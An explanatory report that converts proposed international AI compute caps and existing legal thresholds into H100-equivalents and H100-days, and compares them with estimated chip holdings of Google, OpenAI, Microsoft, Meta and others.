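# National and corporate AI compute holdings compared with proposed compute caps

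## What is being compared, and in what units?

A compute cap limits how much computing power, or compute, anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system or gather in one place. Several research groups have proposed such caps, most of them as part of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of AI more capable than people. US export rules have also restricted access to compute, by limiting the advanced chips that other countries may obtain. How much a cap would constrain companies and governments depends on how much compute they already hold. Few of them publish a figure, so researchers estimate the holdings from sales, spending and electricity use. These estimates are in different units from the caps.

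### Training, inference, chips and clusters

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run sets the weights. A computer runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the developer stops it. Developers begin with a long run on a huge body of data (pre-training), then use further runs to shape the model for particular tasks (post-training). Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a user or carry out a task.

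Training and inference both consist largely of multiplications and additions, and AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of these at once. The best known are Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200. Others include Google's self-designed TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware, gives the H100's 2022 release price as $34,000 and a typical AI chip's power draw as about 1,000 watts. Frontier models need thousands of chips working on one task, so operators network them into clusters in data centres. The same chips can switch between training and inference, and a developer that serves many customers can use only part of its fleet for training at any moment.

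### An amount of work and a speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition. A total in FLOP measures an amount of computation, such as everything that went into one training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster. The two abbreviations look almost the same, and confusing them is like confusing the length of a journey with the speed of the car. A slow cluster can complete a very large run if it has long enough:

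FLOP in a run = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers may have completed larger runs without disclosing them.

A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores the numbers it multiplies. AI developers once worked mainly with 32 binary digits (bits) per number and have moved to 16, then 8, and in some cases 4. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so a figure in FLOP/s means little unless the number of bits is also given.

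### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips would treat an old, slow processor and a new one as equals. The H100-equivalent (H100e) gets round this by expressing every chip as a multiple or fraction of one H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define the unit as 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. They also state it in the unit of US export rules, total processing performance (TPP):

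TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate step is two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The H100's 989 TFLOP/s already includes both operations, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits, the speed doubles to about 1,978 TFLOP/s and the bit length halves, so the TPP is still 15,824.

The same method converts Nvidia's B200 to H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the chip at 9,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which implies about 4,500 at 8 bits and a TPP of about 36,000. Dividing either the 8-bit speed or the TPP by the H100's gives 2.3 H100e. Google's TPUv7 is also about 2.3 H100e, according to Epoch AI. For Amazon's and Huawei's chips, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives either a ratio or a range of speeds.

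| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,978 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,978 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 0.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.3–0.4 |

Reported chip counts can also differ from counts in H100 equivalents (H100e). According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e.

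In an estimate of company holdings that ran to mid-2024, Epoch AI converted chips to H100e by their 16-bit speed. It now uses peak 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for chips with no 8-bit mode. The two methods agree for most recent chips, because their speed, like the H100's, doubles from 16 bits to 8. They differ for older designs. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would have counted as one H100e under the old method and counts as half of one now. Using 4-bit speed would change the numbers again. The think tank IFP estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the US would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Nvidia's newest chips are rated at 8 or 4 bits.

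H100e also leaves out differences in memory and software. The H200 and the H100 have the same peak speed, so each counts as 1 H100e, but according to SemiAnalysis the H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory to the H100's 80, and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to the H100's 3.35. Extra memory and bandwidth matter a great deal in inference, where a chip often waits for data to arrive. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in the stability of their software, and considers the conversion most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. On a newer Epoch index of inference performance, which adds memory and communication between chips, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Since most proposed caps apply to training, H100e is a reasonable unit for comparing them with holdings, though it would be a poor guide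 to how many users a fleet could serve.

Scher and colleagues' draft guards against part of this problem by defining a cluster that needs monitoring as one with more than 16 H100e of speed or more than 16 H100s' worth of memory (1,280 gigabytes). Ten H200s would exceed the memory threshold, although they count as only 10 H100e.

### From chips to training runs

Comparing a cap in FLOP with a fleet in H100e takes one more assumption. Rated speeds are peak figures, as the older essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* points out, and real work falls short of them. Chips wait for memory, for the network and for each other; Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends testing arithmetic, memory and network separately to find which of them holds a workload back. The share of rated speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 50%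 in 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate what training runs cost. With that assumption:

- 1,978 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for one H100
- 9.89 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds = 8.55 × 10^19 FLOP in a day
- 10^24 ÷ (8.55 × 10^19) = about 11,700 H100-days

An H100-day is one H100 working for one day. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 11,700 H100-days, which could be 11,700 H100s for one day or 1,170 for ten days if utilisation is the same at both cluster sizes. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP comes to about 5.9 million H100-days, or about two months on 100,000 H100s.

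The 50% figure is an assumption about good practice, not a measurement of any particular run. At 30%, the same 10^24 FLOP would take about 19,500 H100-days, and at 50% in 16-bit arithmetic it would take about 23,400. An error of that size could change the conclusion for an owner whose fleet is close to a cap, but it matters little for one whose fleet could reach the cap in minutes.

The draft treaty's counting rule is another reason for choosing 8 bits. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore could not halve its official total by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and a chip would use up the allowance at its faster 8-bit rate.

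### Owned, used, clustered and announced

A company's chip count can refer to the chips it owns, the chips it uses, the chips at a single site, or the chips it has announced. The Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and its neighbour Colossus 2 illustrate the differences. Their owner xAI, which develops Grok and is now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Those chips belong in both a table of xAI's holdings and a table of Anthropic's compute use, so adding the two tables would count them twice. Their location also matters for a limit on clusters, because they are all at one site. At the end of 2025, the two data centres together had about 550,000 H100e, and xAI had announced a target of about 1.4 million at Colossus 2 alone. The announced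 chips can't be used for training until they are built, delivered and installed.

Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for the first two meanings. *Data on AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the company that controls it, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the leading developers and counts the computing power they have available for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. A company's total can therefore be higher or lower in the second dataset than in the first. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, while Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can't use a large part of what Google owns because Google rents it to customers or needs it for search and advertising.

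Ownership figures also exceed the compute in operation. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, and the buyer at that point may be a server assembler. Installation then takes weeks or months. By the end of 2025, vendors had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. About 16 million of those were running if chips begin operating one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

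A company's chips may sit in dozens of buildings, so the term "cluster" needs a definition. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to do work together. The last two criteria would still apply if an owner spread one cluster over several sites.

Companies often announce expansions in gigawatts of electricity, and converting gigawatts into chips requires guessing which chips they will install. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 corresponded to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The same power will support more H100 equivalents each year, because the energy efficiency of leading chips has been improving by roughly 40% a year.

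A national total can count the chips on a country's soil or the chips its companies own anywhere. Neither count shows who is using the chips because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) points out, many of the systems in its database are open to customers elsewhere through the cloud.

### Limits on a run, a cluster and imports

The proposed and actual limits also apply to different things. Some apply to training runs and are measured in FLOP. For example, Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with approval and monitoring. In this report, the upper figure is a compute cap and the lower one is a regulated threshold.

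Other limits apply to a cluster and are measured in H100e or another unit of speed. The 16-H100e threshold in the same draft is one example. It would allow larger clusters, but only in facilities that inspectors monitor. The threshold is meant to support the limit on runs, because 16 hidden H100s at 50% utilisation would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Export rules can also limit a country's imports, measured in TPP. An import quota is the closest of the three to a limit on a national stock, but it doesn't cover chips the country makes itself or computing power its companies rent on chips abroad.

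A cap on the size of training runs does not limit how many chips a company can hold. Suppose a law banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and did nothing else. A company with a million H100s could complete about 85 runs a day just below the limit, or use every chip for inference, and stay within the law indefinitely. But a start-up that rented 1,000 H100s for a single run would break the law on the twelfth day.

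## Which compute caps have been proposed, and how many GPUs do they amount to?

Proposed caps on a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, or about 11,700 to 11.7 million H100-days at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Some proposals also limit how much computing speed anyone may gather in one place, with limits ranging from eight graphics processing units (GPUs, such as the H100) to about 100,000.

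Limits in FLOP/s refer to rated speed, so converting them to GPU counts requires only choosing a numerical precision. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 51,000 at 8-bit. The conversions below use 16-bit precision, and the counts would be half as large if the limits refer to 8-bit speeds.

### Two treaties with a cap of 10^24 FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty from the AI company Conjecture, proposed that states ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. Anyone building or using a system in the regulated band would have to show safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The lower threshold is low enough that a server with eight H100s passes it in a day and a half.

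Those conversions treat the treaty's FLOP as 8-bit operations, but Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. The definition has no rule for work done at lower precision. If halving the bits doubles the speed, an H100 does a quarter as many 32-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. The cap of 10^24 FLOP would then equal about 46,800 H100-days instead of 11,700.

Miotti's treaty would ban developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the cap, so a company could not keep running such a system even if it had trained it before the treaty. States would have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, but the treaty would not limit the amount. States would review the cap at least once a year, and an international agency could lift it if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely.

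Two years later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose the same 10^24 FLOP threshold for an agreement led by the United States and China. Their ban is narrower because it applies only to new training. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Miotti's text would outlaw all of these models, while the MIRI agreement would let companies serve them to customers indefinitely, as long as monitors could confirm that the companies' chips were used for nothing else.

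Developers have released the weights of many existing models, so anyone with a copy could keep training it and make it more capable than the cap was meant to allow. Scher and colleagues therefore count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and would ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, or about 1,170 H100-days.

Runs above 10^22 FLOP, about 117 H100-days, need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site before they start. To get it, the developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions, some above the cap, for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

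The limit of 16 H100e on unmonitored clusters would make a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP take two years, but it does much less to protect the post-training limit. At the same rate, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^23 in 73 days, so someone could break the post-training ban in under three months on a cluster that inspectors have no right to monitor. Few people would exceed the cluster limit by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say the limit might need to be lowered, for example to eight.

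*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, puts the cap at eight GPUs. A page on the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, defends a rule that would bar individuals from owning more than about eight H100s without monitoring. It concedes that the rule would hold back a few people with interesting projects, but argues that this is a small harm compared with the extinction that too high a limit might allow. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, according to the page, so the rule would not affect someone with an ordinary gaming computer.

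The website also has its own draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same FLOP limits as the MIRI agreement and a cluster limit of 16 H100e. According to an annotation, this is twice the level that the book calls clearly safe, and probably still safe for some time. The website's draft gives power to a 15-member council, and a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it has asked for more time. The MIRI agreement instead starts with a council of two and requires a signature from both.

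### Two proposals with a cap of 10^27 FLOP

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and lists the thresholds in those that specify them. Its figures for the MIRI agreement match the agreement's text. The column headed "Miotti" refers to *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, not to his earlier draft treaty from 2023. The cap in that column is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the draft treaty.

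According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would also require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP and for processing speeds above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s), and would prohibit speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s). They report that Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes the same two limits on runs but speed limits ten times higher, with a licence required above 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) and a prohibition above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s).

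Limits on a cluster's speed can restrict developers more than limits on the total compute of a training run. If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to each cluster separately, the largest allowed cluster would do 5 × 10^18 operations per second at 50% utilisation and need more than six years to reach the paper's run cap of 10^27 FLOP. In six months, a developer with only one such cluster could complete about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the cap and about a sixth of the estimated compute for xAI's Grok 4. Under Aguirre's limits, the largest allowed cluster would reach the run cap in about 230 days at the same utilisation. That is a plausible length for a training run, so his run cap could be the limit that stops a developer.

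In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also counts compute more broadly, including data preparation, fine-tuning and every other computation that fed into a model. If another AI system produced some of the training data, the count includes that system's work too, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. Read strictly, this rule adds a large model's compute to the total for a small model trained on its answers. Scher and colleagues count only processes that adjust the model's own weights, so a cap of 10^27 FLOP is stricter under Aguirre's rule than under theirs. The difference depends on how much a developer relies on AI-written data.

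### Proposals with other limits, or none

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) surveys proposals published from 2023 to early 2025. One of them, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would reserve development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 292,000 H100-days. The campaign group PauseAI proposed regulating models above 10^25 FLOP, and Robert Trager and colleagues suggested starting regulation at 10^24 FLOP. The paper also recommends its own treaty with a threshold for regulation, but leaves the number to national AI safety institutes.

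*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how to enforce a cap. In a table in a later paper, Koopmanschap and Barten list it as prohibiting runs above 10^25 FLOP. However, its discussion of thresholds mentions 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s only as examples from regulatory proposals, in which exceeding the threshold brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may reflect what he had in mind, but that discussion doesn't justify counting 10^25 FLOP as a cap.

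The paper does show how a cap could apply to individual chips. Under offline licensing, each chip gets a budget in FLOP and stops or slows sharply when the budget runs out, until an authority issues a new licence. An H100 with a budget of 10^21 FLOP would run for about 12 days at 50% utilisation. An authority could refuse to renew licences during a pause, even for chips with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could get around caps on single chips by dividing a large run into many small ones that each stay within the allowance. To prevent this, somebody would still have to add up the work done on different chips.

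The same text also discusses quotas on chip production. The MIRI agreement similarly lets its council limit the annual output of AI chips so that no country can stockpile them and then withdraw. These provisions come closer to limiting the total stock of chips than any cap on runs or clusters, but neither text gives a number for them.

### Thresholds in existing law

Scholefield and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. A developer may exceed either threshold if it meets the obligations that apply.

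US President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for model developers, and a second threshold for data centres. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the US law firm Fenwick, gives the second threshold as 10^20 FLOP/s at a single site with networking of 100 gigabits per second. Aguirre would prohibit operators from exceeding that same speed, whereas the order would only have required them to report.

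The legal thresholds are far above the limit at which the MIRI agreement would ban training. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be five times that limit but half the EU's threshold for additional duties.

| Source of the limit | Limit | What it applies to | Prohibits or regulates | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | AI systems, including their use | Prohibits | 11,700 H100-days (46,800 at 32 bits) |
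| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10^21 FLOP | AI systems, including their use | Regulates | 12 H100-days (47 at 32 bits) |
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP | New training runs | Prohibits | 11,700 H100-days |
| MIRI agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Post-training of older models | Prohibits | 1,170 H100-days |
| MIRI agreement | 10^22 FLOP | Training runs | Regulates | 117 H100-days |
| MIRI agreement | 16 H100e | Clusters | Regulates (monitored sites only) | 16 H100s |
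| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 8 top GPUs of 2024 | Chips without monitoring | Regulates | 8 H100s |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Model development | Prohibits | 292,000 H100-days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Training runs | Prohibits | 11.7 million H100-days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | Training runs | Regulates | 117,000 H100-days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP/s | Processing speed | Prohibits | 10,000 H100s |
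| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | Processing speed | Regulates | 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Training, with all inputs | Prohibits | 11.7 million H100-days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | Training, with all inputs | Regulates | 117,000 H100-days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP/s | Processing speed | Prohibits | 100,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | Processing speed | Regulates | 1,000 H100s |
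| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models | Regulates | 117,000 H100-days |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier models | Regulates | 1.17 million H100-days |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^20 FLOP/s | Single data centres | Regulated (reporting) | 100,000 H100s |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* come from Koopmanschap and Barten. H100-days are based on 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation unless the table lists different assumptions.

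### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from repeating training runs they have already done, while a cap of 10^27, about twice the largest known run, would allow those runs but prevent much larger ones. In a separate post on its choice of thresholds, MIRI puts the cost of a run at 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars, so the lower cap would also affect universities and start-ups. At the same price per operation, a run at 10^27 would cost around a billion dollars, which only a handful of companies and governments could spend.

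MIRI argues for the lower figure because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. The best-known forecasting tool is a set of scaling laws, which relate the compute used in pre-training to the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. Developers use them to estimate a large model's error from the results of smaller ones. But the error doesn't directly show whether a model could run a laboratory or break into a computer network. The laws also hold algorithms and data quality fixed, though both have been improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

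The post gives another reason to set the cap below the current frontier rather than at it. It predicts that an agreement would take one or two years to enter into force, during which better algorithms would let developers do more with each FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as one estimate suggests, a run at the cap would by then match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms available at the time of writing. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, near-frontier models in 2025, fall within that range, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap could therefore allow models as capable as these by the time the agreement took effect.

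Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they judged that models trained at this scale with mid-2025 algorithms were not dangerous. Uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous is a good reason to set a low cap, but it would justify 10^23 just as well. They call their thresholds best guesses, and MIRI describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence.

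MIRI also gives reasons for higher limits. A cap that is too low would deprive people of useful and safe AI systems. Higher limits are also easier to police, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, though MIRI gave this little weight. A reader of the post pointed out that existing laws don't treat a model of 10^24 FLOP as frontier, and predicted that officials would dismiss a ban at that level as too extreme. The same reader suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds more for political feasibility than for safety, and the post's author agreed.

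A cap of 10^27 FLOP avoids much of this resistance. Every publicly known model falls below it, so developers could keep their existing products and train successors of similar size, though they would need a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP. This cap assumes that nothing dangerous can be trained below it, which becomes less likely as algorithms improve. Regulators could refuse to license a run that worried them, but they would need a way to recognise dangerous runs in advance, which MIRI thinks nobody has.

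People disagree about caps partly because they want them for different purposes. Someone worried mainly about unemployment might want no further progress, since even a slightly better model could displace workers. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and expects the danger to begin somewhere above the present frontier. It recommends staying below the frontier only because it doesn't know how far above. Better evidence about where the danger begins could persuade MIRI to accept a higher cap, but it wouldn't sway someone who objects to any improvement.

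A low cap would also take away less than it first appears to, at least in MIRI's version, because people could keep using the models they have. They would lose the models that companies would otherwise have trained, apart from small ones and those granted an exception. How much that matters depends on how valuable the next generation of AI would be, and the advocates of the two caps have no common estimate of that value.

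### Is training compute a good stand-in for capability?

All these proposals regulate compute out of concern about AI capabilities, on the grounds that the two have risen together. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal analysis, points to the pattern behind scaling laws, in which models become more capable as developers train them with more data, parameters and compute. Critics reply that this pattern was observed in past experiments and could break down. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that this makes compute a weak guide to risk.

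Models from 2025 provide some evidence for the critics. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as near the frontier at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Grok 4, from the same year, took about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much compute, but the two models were much closer than that in ability. A threshold set between them would have covered only Grok 4. Researchers also disagree about which operations to count. Some would include only pre-training, and others would add post-training or inference, where extra compute can also improve a model's answers.

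The main reply is that a developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run before it begins, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and the days they will be in use. A cap on capability would depend on tests that nobody can do until the model exists, and MIRI argues that by then it may be too late to contain the model.

Tests of finished models are also less informative than they might seem. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that poor results are more informative than good ones: a model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be no help to a novice in a laboratory. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests cover only dangers that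 somebody has thought of. They would use broad tests to adjust the compute threshold, with the regulator lowering it when a new model matched an older one's performance using less compute.

Other quantities that a developer could report in advance also have problems. Regulators have no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and model architecture is hard to reduce to a number. The number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) is easy to state, but it tends to rise with training compute and is harder for an outsider to monitor than compute. PauseAI's proposal includes models that their developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but PauseAI concedes that such a rule might be hard to enforce. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered adding memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but concluded that these were too complicated for a main trigger.

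Compute is the most usable measure of danger, but not an accurate one. How much accuracy a rule needs depends on what happens at the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, defend training compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. That works well for the EU and California thresholds. If the filter flags a harmless model, its developer does some extra paperwork, and the examination corrects the mistake. A ban has no second stage, so it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it still allows any dangerous model that needs less compute.

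Scher and colleagues try to address the second kind of error by restricting research as well as training. Their agreement would ban work on more efficient algorithms, and its list of approved techniques is meant to keep any that appeared anyway out of monitored runs. If the ban held, the relation between compute and capability would stop shifting, and MIRI thinks forecasts from scaling laws could then become fairly reliable. Compute would be a better proxy for capability under the agreement than it is now, but negotiators would have to choose the first threshold before that improvement.

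## How many AI chips do the largest companies own and use?

At the end of 2025, Google owned AI chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, more than any other company. OpenAI owned almost none but had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, possibly more than Google's AI laboratory had. Epoch AI estimated both figures from vendors' accounts, analysts' reports and company statements.

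Epoch AI estimates chip holdings by working out how many chips each vendor has sold, then dividing those sales among the buyers. It estimates compute use separately, developer by developer.

### Counting chips from revenue and prices

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but it seldom says how many chips it sold. That revenue was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the following year, and $111 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales dataset explains how to estimate chip sales from these figures. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks by Nvidia's executives, and divides each part by an estimated price. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Epoch AI assumes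 a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per B200, which implies sales of between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

Chip prices are hard to determine because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, and large customers negotiate discounts. Reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000. For 2024, the model uses $25,000 to $32,000.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The Blackwell error matters more because one of these chips in Nvidia's usual server rack counts as about 2.5 H100e. On that basis, Huang's figures total about 11.5 million H100e and the model's about 10.7 million. The true gap may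 be smaller if Nvidia sold many of the cheaper, slower Blackwell versions.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so estimating how many it has requires a different method. Broadcom's AI revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion. Roughly 65% of that came from custom chips and the rest from networking, and Google accounted for perhaps $12 billion. To estimate the price of each chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin. The result is about $4,100 for the TPUv6e and $12,000 for the much faster TPUv7, although one research firm puts the TPUv7 at $8,000. At Epoch AI's prices, Google's $12 billion could have bought 2.9 million TPUv6e chips or 1 million TPUv7 chips. The number of chips therefore depends on the mix of versions, which Google does not disclose, and Epoch AI's estimate of the mix relies heavily on conversations with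 specialists.

Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which is a little over 900,000 H100e. It also has between 200,000 and 1 million older chips of its own design, each less than a third as fast as a Trainium2. AMD's AI chips are harder to count than Amazon's because AMD reports a single revenue figure for AI chips and ordinary server processors. The most definite figure it has given is more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024. In 2025, AI chips made up an estimated 25% to 53% of AMD's data-centre revenue, depending on the quarter.

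The count leaves out several smaller chip families, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia and Intel's Gaudi. Meta has said it uses "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks the missing families together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

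Nvidia has repeatedly said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, but the group it counts has changed. In most of its statements up to July 2025, it put "large cloud service providers" at about 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners dataset takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia put "hyperscalers", its term for the largest data-centre operators, at slightly over 50%. This group also included Meta, which buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's output, so the other four companies' share must have fallen.

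These statements constrain estimates of the group's total but do not show how much each company bought. For that, Epoch AI relies mainly on two outside estimates, one by Bloomberg's analysts and one by the research firm Omdia.

| Company | Nvidia chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg) | Data-centre share adopted for 2024 | Data-centre share adopted for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
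| Microsoft | 485,000 | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 9.3% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 5.6% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | no estimate | about 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are lower than the adopted ones partly because they are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips. Hyperscalers do not buy these chips, under an assumption of the model. Data-centre sales made up about 88% of total revenue in 2024, so 19% of total revenue is roughly 21% of data-centre revenue.

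A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, since hyperscalers pay an estimated 5–10% less than other customers. If h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, a discount of 5–10% gives hyperscalers 1.03 to 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average. Applied to Microsoft's purchases of Hopper chips in 2024, the method gives:

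- 2.7 million Hopper chips sold × 21% = 567,000
- 567,000 × 1.03 to 1.06 = about 584,000 to 601,000

Omdia's count for Microsoft was about 100,000 lower. Its figure for Nvidia's total sales was lower too, possibly because it covered only part of the year.

The same calculation gives Meta 306,000 to 315,000 Hopper chips. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 that year, which would have been about 12.5% of the total, but it never confirmed that it had done so. Omdia's figure is 224,000. Although Meta is one of Nvidia's best-documented customers, the highest of these figures is about 50% higher than the lowest.

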